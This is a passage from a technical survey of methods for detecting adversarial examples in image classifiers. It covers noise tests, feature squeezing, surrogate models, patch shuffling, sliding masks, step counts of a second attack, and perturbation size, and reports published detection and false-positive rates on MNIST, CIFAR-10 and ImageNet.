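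More draws make the estimate more reliable. At σ = 0.1, the closer image has a 69 per cent chance of keeping its label on one draw, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of keeping it on every one of ten draws. Each draw requires another pass through the classifier, and the random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many.

The noise test can distinguish images that have the same entropy. In a two-class problem, two images with a margin of 4 both have an entropy of 0.09, but the boundary could be 0.05 away from one and 0.5 away from the other if the scores change more steeply around the first. Noise with σ = 0.1 would flip the label of the closer image on 31 per cent of draws and almost never flip the other. The Carlini-Wagner images that escaped the entropy limits on CNNSpot may, like the first image, have been close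 to the boundary.

Images deep inside the wrong class resist noise because the boundary is usually farther away and because softmax outputs change little with the scores when the margin is large. For example, if noise lowers the margin by 1 in a two-class problem, Δ is 0.47 for a starting margin of 0.1, 0.06 for a starting margin of 4, and 0.00016 for a starting margin of 10.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, avoided the softmax problem by measuring class scores. They added noise to the image many times and computed how much, on average, it raised each other class's score relative to the predicted class's score. From each of these shifts, they subtracted the average shift for genuine images with the same predicted label, then divided by the standard deviation for those images. They treated the image as suspicious if the result was large for any class.

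For example, suppose noise raises the score of cat relative to bus by 0.5 on average in genuine pictures of buses, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The classifier labels an incoming image as a bus, with a margin of 10 over cat, and noise cuts the margin to 7.5. This shift of 2.5 is five standard deviations above the average, although Δ would be only about 0.001. The large shift towards cat also suggests that the true label is cat.

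This test needs a baseline for every pair of predicted class and rival class, which means 90 baselines for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000 classes. It fails if an adversarial image's scores are as steady under noise as a genuine image's. An informed attacker can aim for this by adding noise during the attack, as Yu and colleagues did in their simulation.

### Removing fine detail, or changing the model

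In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing, which disturbs the image with filters that remove fine detail instead of with random noise. One filter reduces the number of colour levels, and others smooth the image by combining each pixel with its neighbours or with similar patches elsewhere. The detector computes the L1 distance between the probabilities for the original and the squeezed image, the same formula as Δ. With 5 bits per colour, the 32 levels are about 8 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a change of 1 to a pixel usually disappears, while a change of 25 does not.

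In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) compared feature squeezing with a method that changes the model instead of the image. They trained simple classifiers, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, to imitate a deep network's predictions. These surrogates took as input the raw pixels, a summary of the edges in the image, or the values the network computes just before its final layer. They assumed that a perturbation designed for the deep network would affect a simple model differently.

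They scored the surrogates in three ways. Prediction Deviation flags an image when the surrogate and the network give different labels. Distance Deviation uses the L1 distance between the two models' probabilities, like Δ but with a second model in place of a second image. Confidence Drop flags an image when the surrogate's highest probability is below a threshold, so despite its name it does not measure a change in confidence. The final detectors combined several surrogates by voting.

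On CIFAR-10, with a deep network that was 94.5 per cent accurate, the percentages of images flagged were:

| Images | Feature squeezing | Confidence Drop | Prediction Deviation | Confidence Drop and Prediction Deviation together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.1 | 53.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| DeepFool | 93.9 | 57.3 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| JSMA | 74.8 | 69.9 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
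| FGSM, limit 0.1 | 3.2 | 100 | 81.6 | 100 |
| BIM, limit 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 56.2 | 100 |
| PGD, limit 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 22.6 | 100 |

Feature squeezing caught nearly all the minimum-distortion images and none of the BIM or PGD images. We would expect this if the minimum-distortion images lie near the decision boundary and the others lie deep in the wrong class. However, the BIM and PGD attacks were very strong. Their limit of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is about 25 on the 0–255 scale, three times the largest limit that Ma and colleagues used, and a change that large is easy to see in a small photograph.

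The zeros may also depend on the set-up. Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce Xu and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 results, which included an average detection rate of 83.6 per cent on FGSM- and BIM-type attacks. They suggested that the results differed because they had generated their adversarial images by attacking a network that output class scores, whereas Xu and colleagues had attacked one that ended in softmax.

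On CIFAR-10, Confidence Drop missed nearly half the Carlini-Wagner images. On MNIST it caught all of them but only 50 per cent of BIM images with a perturbation limit of 0.1, and it flagged 4.9 per cent of genuine digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it caught 97.8 per cent of all successful attacks with 5.5 per cent false positives. Feature squeezing caught 97.1 per cent on MNIST but only 62.4 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, where it detected 24 per cent of DeepFool images.

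These results assume that the defender knows which attacks to expect. Feldsar and colleagues chose each detector's settings using 300 adversarial images from every attack, then tested on 700 others. They described the results as an upper bound and repeated the test with settings chosen on one attack at a time. They scored each detector out of 100, combining its detection rate with the share of genuine images it accepts. For feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the score ranged from 5 to 67 depending on which attack they used to choose the settings.

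### Rearranging or covering parts of the image

Noise and squeezing keep the disturbed image similar to the original. *ShuffleDetect* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2023) disturbs the image much more, by cutting it into square patches and rearranging them at random. It does this 100 times and flags the image if the classifier's label changes in more than a set share of the rearrangements. Because the method uses only labels, it misses sharp falls in confidence that leave the label unchanged.

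The distance to the boundary explains less here, because shuffling moves an image far from where it started. Chitic and colleagues assumed instead that shuffling damages the adversarial pattern more than it damages the object. In an earlier experiment they had tried four patch sizes on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with one rearrangement for each size. The adversarial images came from targeted attacks, either BIM or an evolutionary attack, which changes pixels at random and keeps the changes that raise the target's probability. The percentages of images that kept their label were:

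| Patches | Genuine | BIM | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 16 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 41.8 | 4.5 |

As with σ, a weak disturbance leaves too many adversarial labels intact and a strong one destroys the genuine labels as well. Chitic and colleagues chose 16 patches. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and attacked ten networks in eight ways, dropping the combinations of attack and network that rarely succeeded. The average percentages of images flagged, at a low and a high threshold, were:

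| Images | Label changed in at least 51% | Label changed in at least 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 32.7 | 15.0 |
| All targeted attacks | 100 | 99.3 |
| DeepFool | 95.8 | 82.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 90.3 | 69.7 |
| FGSM | 87.3 | 60.7 |
| BIM, untargeted | 83.8 | 59.3 |
| PGD (L2), untargeted | 79.0 | 51.4 |

The detector flags one genuine photograph in three at the low threshold and about one in seven at the high one, though Chitic and colleagues describe these false positive rates as low. Both rates would probably be higher in practice, because all ten networks classified the 100 photographs correctly before any disturbance.

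Targeted attacks are much easier to detect with this method. The target classes had little in common with the originals; one attack caused brown bears to be classified as pirate ships. When shuffling breaks the adversarial pattern, hardly anything in the picture still supports the label. An untargeted attack often ends in a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and the patches may still support that label after shuffling.

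*ShuffleDetect* also tested feature squeezing on the same 100 ImageNet photographs. Feature squeezing caught 94.7 per cent of untargeted BIM images, compared with 83.8 per cent for shuffling. For the untargeted evolutionary attack, it caught 40.6 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for shuffling. Overall, shuffling caught slightly more, at 92.2 per cent to 89.7 per cent, but only at the low threshold, where it also flagged a third of genuine images. This lead would mean little if feature squeezing flagged fewer genuine images.

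Feature squeezing caught almost all BIM images on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. The size of the attack probably explains much of the gap, though the networks and datasets also differed. The ImageNet attack could change each pixel by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, while the CIFAR-10 attack could change it by 25 or more. Reducing an image to 32 colour levels usually removes changes as small as 1.

Chitic and colleagues report that 100 rearrangements took about 8 seconds per photograph, almost all of it spent running the classifier. The rearrangements can run in parallel. Reusing the same set for every image saves a little time, but an attacker might work out the set and adapt to it. Drawing new random rearrangements or noise for each image avoids this weakness.

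Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, covered one region of the image at a time. They slid a dark square across CIFAR-10 images, ran the classifier at each position, and computed the entropy of its output. Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy (SMCE) is the average over all n positions:

SMCE = (H₁ + … + Hₙ) / n

Hᵢ is the prediction entropy, in bits, when the square is at position i. By default, the detector flags images with a score above 0.1, out of a maximum of 3.32 bits for ten classes.

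The SMCE formula does not compare predictions with one another, although Li and colleagues present it as a measure of how much confidence fluctuates. It therefore gives a high score to an image with a steady but uncertain output, and it can give a low score to an image whose label keeps changing if each prediction is confident. If the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.99 at half the positions and dog 0.99 at the other half, every output has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so SMCE is 0.08 and the detector accepts the image. The average L1 distance from the original prediction would be 0.98, which is clearly suspicious. Smith and Gal's mutual information would also detect this disagreement.

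Li and colleagues tested a network with 96 per cent accuracy and a square of 7 by 7 pixels. They reported precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) and the detection rate. If there are equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images, which agrees with their accuracy figures, the false positive rates follow:

| First attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
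| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

The false positive rate differs between rows because Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack. A working detector would have to use one threshold without knowing the attack, so its results would be worse in at least some rows. Even with this advantage, the detector caught 81 per cent of the BIM images but also flagged more than half of the genuine ones. Li and colleagues found that BIM, PGD and APGD images had similar scores to genuine images. They suggest that some attacks add features of the wrong class and remove features of the right one, so the classifier keeps the wrong label when part of the picture is covered.

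### Genuine images that trigger false alarms

An ambiguous genuine image, such as a photograph of a small, blurred animal, can lie close to a decision boundary without any attack. If it is 0.05 from the boundary, noise flips its label as often as it flips the label of an adversarial image at the same distance. Taking more noise samples doesn't help tell the two apart, because it only measures the same flip rate more precisely.

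A less accurate classifier gives ambiguous predictions for more images. Li and colleagues attribute many high scores among genuine images to the network not having learned to classify those images well. When the network was 96 per cent accurate, their detector classified between 62.5 and 96 per cent of images correctly, depending on the attack. With a version of the same network that was 80.8 per cent accurate, the range fell to between 52 and 78 per cent (guessing would give 50).

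Some genuine images are unstable even when the classifier labels them correctly. Chitic and colleagues found that shuffling changed the label of a genuine photograph in 35 per cent of rearrangements on average, but the photographs varied widely. About 37 of the 100 photographs changed label in at most 5 rearrangements, while about 11 changed in more than 95. Seven photographs changed in more than 91 rearrangements on all ten networks. Raising the threshold can't remove such false alarms without missing most of the attacks, and switching to another of the ten networks would not help either.

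The cause of a false alarm also depends on the disturbance. Shuffling disrupts the recognition of objects that the classifier identifies by their overall shape. A mask can cover the detail that distinguishes two similar classes, and feature squeezing may remove a fine texture that the classifier needs. With surrogate models, false alarms arise when the simple model fails to imitate the deep one. Feldsar and colleagues note that the false positive rate of Prediction Deviation depends entirely on how well the surrogate imitates the deep model, because the method has no threshold to adjust.

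## Counting the steps a second attack needs

Random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary, so it has to be strong to reveal how close the boundary is. An adversarial attack uses the classifier's gradients to move the image more or less directly towards the boundary. A detector can therefore attack each incoming image itself and count the steps until the label changes. This is the second attack, since the image may already have been attacked once to make it adversarial. A low count suggests that the image was close to the boundary when it arrived.

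### The procedure

With the basic iterative method (BIM) as the second attack, the detector does the following:

1. Classify the incoming image and store the predicted label.
2. Set the step count K to 0.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, and move every pixel by α in whichever direction raises that loss. Keep the pixels within their valid range, and add 1 to K.
4. Classify the changed image. If the label differs from the stored one, stop and return K.
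5. If K has reached the cap, stop and record that the label never changed. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The detector then throws the changed image away, because it needs only the count.

The second attack lowers the probability of the predicted label because the detector has no access to the true one. If someone has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it a bus, the second attack lowers the probability of bus. The smallest change that stops the classifier from predicting bus often makes it predict cat again.

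Suppose, for simplicity, that each step lowers the margin by a fixed amount. The three images from the entropy example had margins of 4.6, 0.1 and 9.9, and their step counts for three sizes of step would be:

| Image | Margin | 0.07 per step | 0.7 per step | 7 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 4.6 | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 9.9 | 142 | 15 | 2 |

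A detector that flags low step counts catches the second image but accepts the third, so some detectors flag unusually high counts instead.

Like the noise score, the count can separate images with the same entropy, because it also depends on how steeply the scores change. Suppose two images both have a margin of 4, and each step lowers the first image's margin by 0.7 and the second's by 3. The first image then needs 6 steps and the second needs 2.

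### Step size, limit and cap

When the steps are too large, the genuine photograph and the adversarial image near the boundary both flip at once, as the last column of the table shows. Smaller steps separate the two images, but the attack takes longer because it needs more steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The step size should also stay fixed during the run. If the steps shrink, a late step changes the image less than an early one, and the count becomes harder to interpret.

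With a fixed α, the count also gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. After K steps of BIM, no pixel value has changed by more than Kα. If α is 0.005 on the 0–1 scale and the label changes at step 14, the boundary is at most 0.07 away in the L-infinity norm. The true distance may be much shorter, because the attack can take an indirect path. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) measures how far the second attack moves the image instead of counting steps.

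BIM normally keeps every pixel within ε of its original value so that people won't notice the change. A detector's changes don't need to be hidden, and a tight limit can make the step count unreliable. With α at 0.005 and ε at 0.05, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after ten steps. If the decision boundary lies outside the limit, the label will never change, no matter how many steps are allowed.

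The attack must stop at the first label change, because otherwise every image would get the same step count. An engineer who takes an attack from a standard library may have to add this rule. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), the ordinary PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox always runs the full number of steps without checking for success along the way.

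The cap matters most for images whose labels are hard to change. If the cap is 10, an image that needs 11 steps and one that needs 300 get the same reading. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao and colleagues raised the maximum for BIM from Foolbox's default of 10 to 500, which made the difference between genuine and adversarial images clearer. They left nearly all other settings at their defaults and suggested that tuning might improve the results.

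A high cap makes genuine images slow to check, since they usually need the most steps. In *Attack as Detection*, their 2024 extension of this work, Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that the detector can stop as soon as the count reaches its decision threshold. If the detector flags only images that flip in fewer than 35 steps, an image that still has its original label after 35 will pass whatever happens next. Stopping there changes neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate, but it leaves the exact counts of the accepted images unknown. The operator would need those counts to raise the threshold later or to look for suspiciously high ones.

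Some runs could end even earlier. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* describes how to detect when PGD with a fixed step size has entered a cycle, after which further steps will never change the label. Stopping at that point often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on several ImageNet models. The paper uses this check to speed up robustness tests, but a detector whose second attack has a perturbation limit could use it too. The paper also found that most of the images PGD flips need far fewer steps than the cap, even on models trained to resist attacks.

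### Why adversarial images should flip sooner

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to expect a second attack to need few steps to flip an adversarial image. Training lowers the loss on genuine images, which tends to place them and similar new images well inside their class. An attacker who wants an invisible change has little reason to go far past the class boundary, so most of the images around an adversarial one still belong to the original class.

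They tested this with CLEVER scores, which were higher on average for genuine images than for adversarial ones. CLEVER samples the classifier's gradients at points around an image and uses the largest to estimate how quickly the margin could fall.

The gap between genuine and adversarial images depended on the class towards which they measured. Here is the average score of the genuine images divided by the average over all four groups of adversarial images:

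| Distance measured towards | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any other class | 74.8 | 4.8 |
| The second most likely class | 74.6 | 4.8 |
| The fifth most likely class | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| The least likely class | 20.3 | 2.9 |

For an adversarial image, the second most likely class is often the class of the original picture, which is a short distance away. A second attack aimed at the least likely class does not benefit from this closeness. Zhao and colleagues therefore used untargeted second attacks where they could, and aimed for the second most likely class when an attack required a target.

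The large MNIST ratios shrank when Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement for the 2024 paper with a newly trained network and Foolbox's default attack settings. Genuine images scored 2.2 times as high as FGSM images, down from 33 times in 2021, and 3.1 times as high as BIM images, down from 139. The order stayed the same and the difference was still far too large to be due to chance, but its size clearly depends on the network and the attack settings.

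The 2024 paper also measured backdoored images, which contain a pattern that the network has learned to give a chosen label because an attacker tampered with its training data. These images had about twice the CLEVER score of genuine ones because the pattern has to work on many different pictures. A rule that flags low step counts would accept them.

CLEVER is too slow to use as a detector. On a GTX 1080 graphics card, computing an untargeted score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST digit and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Zhao and colleagues proposed step counts as a faster substitute. They attacked 100 images from each dataset with JSMA, and the images with higher CLEVER scores generally took longer to flip.

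### Choosing the second attack

Zhao and colleagues tested which attacks gave useful measurements by running eight of them on genuine MNIST images and on adversarial images made with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They compared running times first because some attacks have no meaningful step count.

FGSM did not work well as a second attack because it always takes one step, so it needed about the same time for genuine and adversarial images. A detector could still check whether that step changed the label, but this would only sort images into two groups.

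The Carlini-Wagner attack also gave unreliable readings, although it takes many steps. Because it uses a binary search, it may change the label early and then continue for thousands of steps to find a smaller perturbation, or stop because the search has stalled. Its total running time therefore depends on both the search and the distance to the decision boundary.

L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack, separated the groups but was slow. Local Search Attack, which does not use gradients, often failed to change the label and had many extreme running times.

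Zhao and colleagues kept the remaining four:

- BIM moves every pixel by the same amount at each step, so it measures progress in the L-infinity norm.
- BIM2, the L2 version of BIM, follows the gradient after rescaling it to a fixed length.
- JSMA changes one pixel per step, so its count is close to the number of pixels it had to change.
- The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted labels, which suits an operator who doesn't want to give the detector access to the model's gradients.

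The Boundary Attack needs a different stopping rule, because it starts from an image that already has another label and moves towards the incoming image. The detector counts the steps until the mean squared difference between the two images falls below 0.02.

Running times and step counts showed the same pattern for all four attacks. Zhao and colleagues chose step counts because running time also depends on the computer and what else it is doing.

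A 2024 study tested whether the average step counts of genuine and adversarial images differed. The p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁷ for JSMA to 10⁻³⁵ for BIM, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But with a thousand images in a group, even a small difference between averages can be highly significant, so AUROC is more informative about how well the counts work for single images.

### How well the counts separate the images

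Zhao and colleagues tested the counts on three sets of networks taken from earlier studies. With BIM as the second attack, the AUROCs on the three CIFAR-10 networks were:

| First attack | Network with 80.3% accuracy | Network with 90.5% accuracy | Network with 96.2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| BIM | 0.864 | not tested | not tested |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
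| DeepFool | not tested | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.998 |

On MNIST, every AUROC with BIM as the second attack was at least 0.987. On ImageNet they were between 0.973 and 0.981.

The contrast is sharpest in the first column, where the counts separated Carlini-Wagner images from genuine ones almost perfectly, but an FGSM image on the same network flipped sooner than a genuine image in only about 71 per cent of pairs. The other three choices of second attack did worse on FGSM, scoring between 0.647 and 0.698. Local intrinsic dimensionality, an earlier method based on how an image's neighbours are distributed around it, did better at 0.789.

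Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose accuracy is only 80.3 per cent. Many genuine images therefore lie close to a decision boundary and flip almost as quickly as the FGSM images. The 2024 paper adds that the robustness of genuine images on this network is skewed, with many low values and a tail of high ones. The researchers recommend using a more accurate network or one trained to resist attacks.

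This can't be the whole explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner test used the same weak network. The adversarial images' distance from the decision boundary matters too. Judging by their CLEVER scores, the Carlini-Wagner images lay almost on the boundary, while the FGSM images were nearly as far from it as genuine ones. A second attack could therefore flip the Carlini-Wagner images in fewer steps than even a fragile genuine image would need.

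The improvement on the more accurate networks only partly supports the explanation. The FGSM attacks on the first two networks used the same limit of 0.05, and the AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.899. The attack on the third network used a version of FGSM that limits the L2 size of the change, so its AUROC of 0.998 does not show the effect of accuracy alone. The Carlini-Wagner result fell from 0.998 to 0.918 between the first and second networks, although accuracy rose. The attack on the second network put 30 times as much weight on changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small, which may have pushed the images further past the boundary.

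For the BIM row, Zhao and colleagues tested only BIM-a, which stops just past the boundary, where a step count works best. The 0.864 is therefore little evidence of how the method performs on iterated attacks that run for a fixed number of steps, such as BIM-b.

Another of their experiments shows how much this matters. They raised κ, the Carlini-Wagner setting that controls how far the wrong class must lead, from 0 to 8. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average number of steps needed to change the label rose about 25-fold, from 1.4 to 34.4, while the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only 2.4-fold, from 0.41 to 0.99.

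BIM was the best second attack in most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, and the Boundary Attack was usually the worst. On ImageNet, JSMA did better than BIM against three of the four first attacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a BIM step is too coarse for large images because it changes every pixel at once. With BIM, adversarial ImageNet images flipped after 1 step on average and genuine ones after 4. With JSMA, the averages were 6 and 67. Counts as low as BIM's produce many ties and leave only a few possible thresholds.

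### From a count to a decision

Zhao and colleagues built two kinds of detector from the counts. The first uses the k-nearest-neighbour method, with stored step counts from 1,000 genuine and 1,000 adversarial images. It finds the 100 stored counts closest to a new image's count and flags the image if most of them came from adversarial images.

The method can combine several second attacks by storing a list of counts for each image. The distances between these lists depend on the scale of each count. On CIFAR-10, the average counts of genuine and adversarial images differed by 27 steps for JSMA and 492 for the Boundary Attack. Without rescaling, the Boundary Attack's counts will largely determine which neighbours are closest, although that attack was usually the least accurate of the four.

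The second kind of detector needs no adversarial images. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the counts for genuine images, and converts a new count K into a z-score:

z = (K − μ) / σ

The z-score is how many standard deviations the count lies above or below the average for genuine images. Zhao and colleagues flagged images with a z-score below −1.28, because 10 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

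On CIFAR-10, BIM needed an average of 65 steps to flip genuine images and 14 to flip adversarial ones. The standard deviation is not reported, so this example assumes it is 30. An image that flips after 14 steps has a z-score of (14 − 65) / 30 = −1.7, and the detector flags it. An image that takes 40 steps has a z-score of −0.83 and passes. The threshold is 65 − 1.28 × 30, or about 26.6, so the detector flags images that flip in 26 or fewer steps.

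The cutoff depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 50, the cutoff would fall to about 1, and the detector would flag almost nothing because every count is at least 1. A spread that large is possible because counts can run into the hundreds. The normal distribution fits such lopsided data poorly, so Zhao and colleagues apply a Box-Cox transformation when the counts are not roughly normal. Box-Cox transformations are a family of power functions, including the logarithm, that shorten a long tail. The detector then computes the z-scores from the transformed counts.

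The z-score method combines several second attacks by using a separate detector for each and counting the detectors' votes. Zhao and colleagues used four detectors and flagged an image when at least two of them did.

### Results of the combined detectors

For these tests they used the CIFAR-10 network with 90.5 per cent accuracy, the MNIST network from the same earlier study, and the ImageNet network. With all four second attacks combined, the percentages of images flagged were:

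| Images | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10, z-score | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| FGSM | 82.9 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.9 | 78.9 | 94.4 | 96.4 |

On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour detector caught at least 99.2 per cent of each kind of adversarial image and flagged 1.9 per cent of genuine ones. The z-score detector caught at least 95.7 per cent of each kind and flagged 5.2 per cent of genuine ones.

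The nearest-neighbour detector had an advantage on CIFAR-10 because its stored examples came from the same four attacks as the test images. The z-score detector was given no adversarial images beforehand, which is closer to the situation of an operator facing an unknown attacker. It missed 29 per cent of FGSM images and 21 per cent of Carlini-Wagner images.

Zhao and colleagues summarise these results as average accuracies. The combined nearest-neighbour detector averaged 99.35 per cent on MNIST, 92.66 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 94.48 per cent on ImageNet. The z-score version averaged 98.02, 87.32 and 96.24 per cent. These averages give the same weight to each attack and to the genuine images. On CIFAR-10, genuine images therefore count for only a fifth of the average, and a detector that flagged every image would score 80 per cent. The separate detection and false positive rates are a better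 guide, especially for an operator who expects attacks to be rare.

Combining attacks did not consistently improve detection accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 87.90 per cent with BIM alone to 92.66 per cent with all four attacks, but the z-score accuracy rose only from 87.23 to 87.32 per cent. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour accuracy was 95.08 per cent with BIM2 alone, slightly higher than with the combination.

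One reason may be that detectors using different second attacks wrongly flag the same genuine images. If four detectors each flagged 10 per cent of genuine images independently, at least two would agree on 5.2 per cent of them. The measured rate matched this on MNIST but was 9.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 per cent on ImageNet. If a genuine image is close to a decision boundary, its classification is probably easy to flip whether the attack changes one pixel at a time or all of them together.

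On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues also varied the z-score cutoff and the number of votes required:

| Cutoff | Votes required | Genuine images flagged | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 10.1% | 99.7% |
| −1.28 | 2 | 5.2% | 98.7% |
| −1.64 | 2 | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| −1.96 | 2 | 1.3% | 87.4% |
| −1.28 | 1 | 25.2% | 99.9% |
| −1.28 | 3 | 0.7% | 93.5% |
| −1.28 | 4 | 0.0% | 72.9% |

Requiring a third vote flagged fewer genuine images and more adversarial ones than lowering the cutoff to −1.96. This advantage may not hold on CIFAR-10, where the four detectors seem to err on the same images more often.

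The nearest-neighbour results on MNIST changed little when the number of neighbours varied between 50 and 200, but replacing the method made more difference. A support vector machine with default settings accepted only 64.2 per cent of genuine images and caught 77.9 per cent of adversarial ones, while nearest neighbours accepted 98.1 per cent and caught 99.6 per cent. A random forest accepted 94.6 per cent and caught 90.2 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that different classification algorithms give similar accuracy.

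### The cost of counting

To measure the cost, Zhao and colleagues compared single z-score detectors with model mutation, an earlier method that makes slightly altered copies of the network and checks how often they disagree with the original label. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted at least as many genuine images as model mutation did. On CIFAR-10, model mutation accepted only 74 per cent, so all the detectors in this comparison could flag up to 26 per cent of genuine images:

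| Method | Average queries, adversarial | Average queries, genuine | Threshold (steps) | Milliseconds per query | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 14 | 65 | 35 | 16 | 93.0% |
| BIM2 | 29 | 129 | 71 | 17 | 92.7% |
| JSMA | 6 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 92.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 252 | 744 | 409 | 43 | 87.7% |
| Model mutation | 67 | 376 | – | 79 | 90.6% |

Multiplying the number of queries by the time per query gives about 0.2 seconds for an average adversarial image with BIM and 1 second for a genuine one. The Boundary Attack takes about 32 seconds for a genuine image. Stopping BIM at its threshold of 35 steps would limit the time to 0.56 seconds per image. An operator checking a large stream of mostly genuine photographs would need close to that much time for most of them, while computing the entropy adds almost no time to the original classification.

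Adversarial images are easier to detect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 partly because their step counts overlap much less with those of genuine images. On MNIST, BIM needed an average of 148 steps to flip genuine digits and 16 to flip adversarial ones. A threshold of 122 steps flagged about 10 per cent of genuine digits, so most needed well over 100. On CIFAR-10, genuine photographs needed an average of 65 steps, but about a quarter flipped within 35.

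BIM was the fastest attack on ImageNet, averaging about 18 milliseconds for an adversarial photograph and 72 for a genuine one. It caught 95.2 per cent of the adversarial images and flagged 10.4 per cent of the genuine ones. JSMA caught 95.4 per cent and flagged 11.4 per cent, but took about 1.6 seconds for a genuine photograph. The finer step counts made little difference at these thresholds.

### Results against informed attackers

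All the detection rates so far are for attackers who did not know about the detector. Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who did, and their abstract reports a 0 per cent attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The rate was 72 per cent for a network protected only by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images to resist them. Adding the step-count detector reduced this to zero for Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0, and to at most 3 per cent across all the values of κ they tried.

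Much of this protection came from adversarial training, especially at high κ. With adversarial training alone, the success rate of attacks limited to an L2 perturbation below 1.6 fell to 21 per cent at κ = 10 and to zero from κ = 15. Zhao and colleagues do not report a corresponding result for step counting alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

On MNIST, combining the step count with a detector that uses an autoencoder to find large perturbations reduced attack success from 100 per cent to zero. The step count alone detected every adversarial digit up to κ = 15 and missed about 3 per cent at κ = 20. The autoencoder alone missed about 21 per cent at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20.

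## Measuring how far a second attack has to move the image

A step count is a cheap substitute for the distance between an image and the decision boundary. A detector can estimate that distance more directly by measuring how far the second attack has moved the image when its label changes. If x is the incoming image and x″ is the version with the new label, the score is

r = ‖x″ − x‖

and a low value is suspicious. As with step counts, an image that an attacker has pushed far past the boundary gets a high value.

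r is more precise than a step count only if the second attack searches for a small change. One step of BIM moves every pixel by α whether the decision boundary is very close or almost a full step away, so r is the same in both cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack suits this score better. Zhao and colleagues rejected it for counting steps because it may keep searching long after the label changes, but the size of its final perturbation is meaningful however long the search takes. FGSM can also be used if the detector raises ε gradually until the label changes and takes the size of the perturbation at that point as the score.

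### Attacking adversarial images again

In *Properties of adv−1* (2018), Worzyk and Kramer attacked adversarial images a second time and compared the sizes of the two perturbations. They used FGSM, BIM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and the virtual adversarial method, which looks for the small change that alters the output probabilities most. With each attack they made 1,000 adversarial images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, except for JSMA on ImageNet, which needed too much computing power. They kept only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Then they ran every attack on all the adversarial images and recorded the L2 size of each new perturbation.

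For each pair of attacks, they calculated 99 per cent confidence intervals for the average size of the perturbation on genuine images and on adversarial ones. If the whole interval for adversarial images lay below the one for genuine images, the second attack had clearly needed a smaller change on average. Three of the attacks achieved this for most first attacks:

| Second attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
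|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| JSMA | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | not tested |

BIM images were the hardest to detect. Worzyk and Kramer made them with CleverHans's default settings, and its ordinary PGD code does not stop when the label changes, so the images probably lay well inside the wrong class. FGSM images were easier to detect than usual because they raised ε only until the attack succeeded, which left the images close to the boundary.

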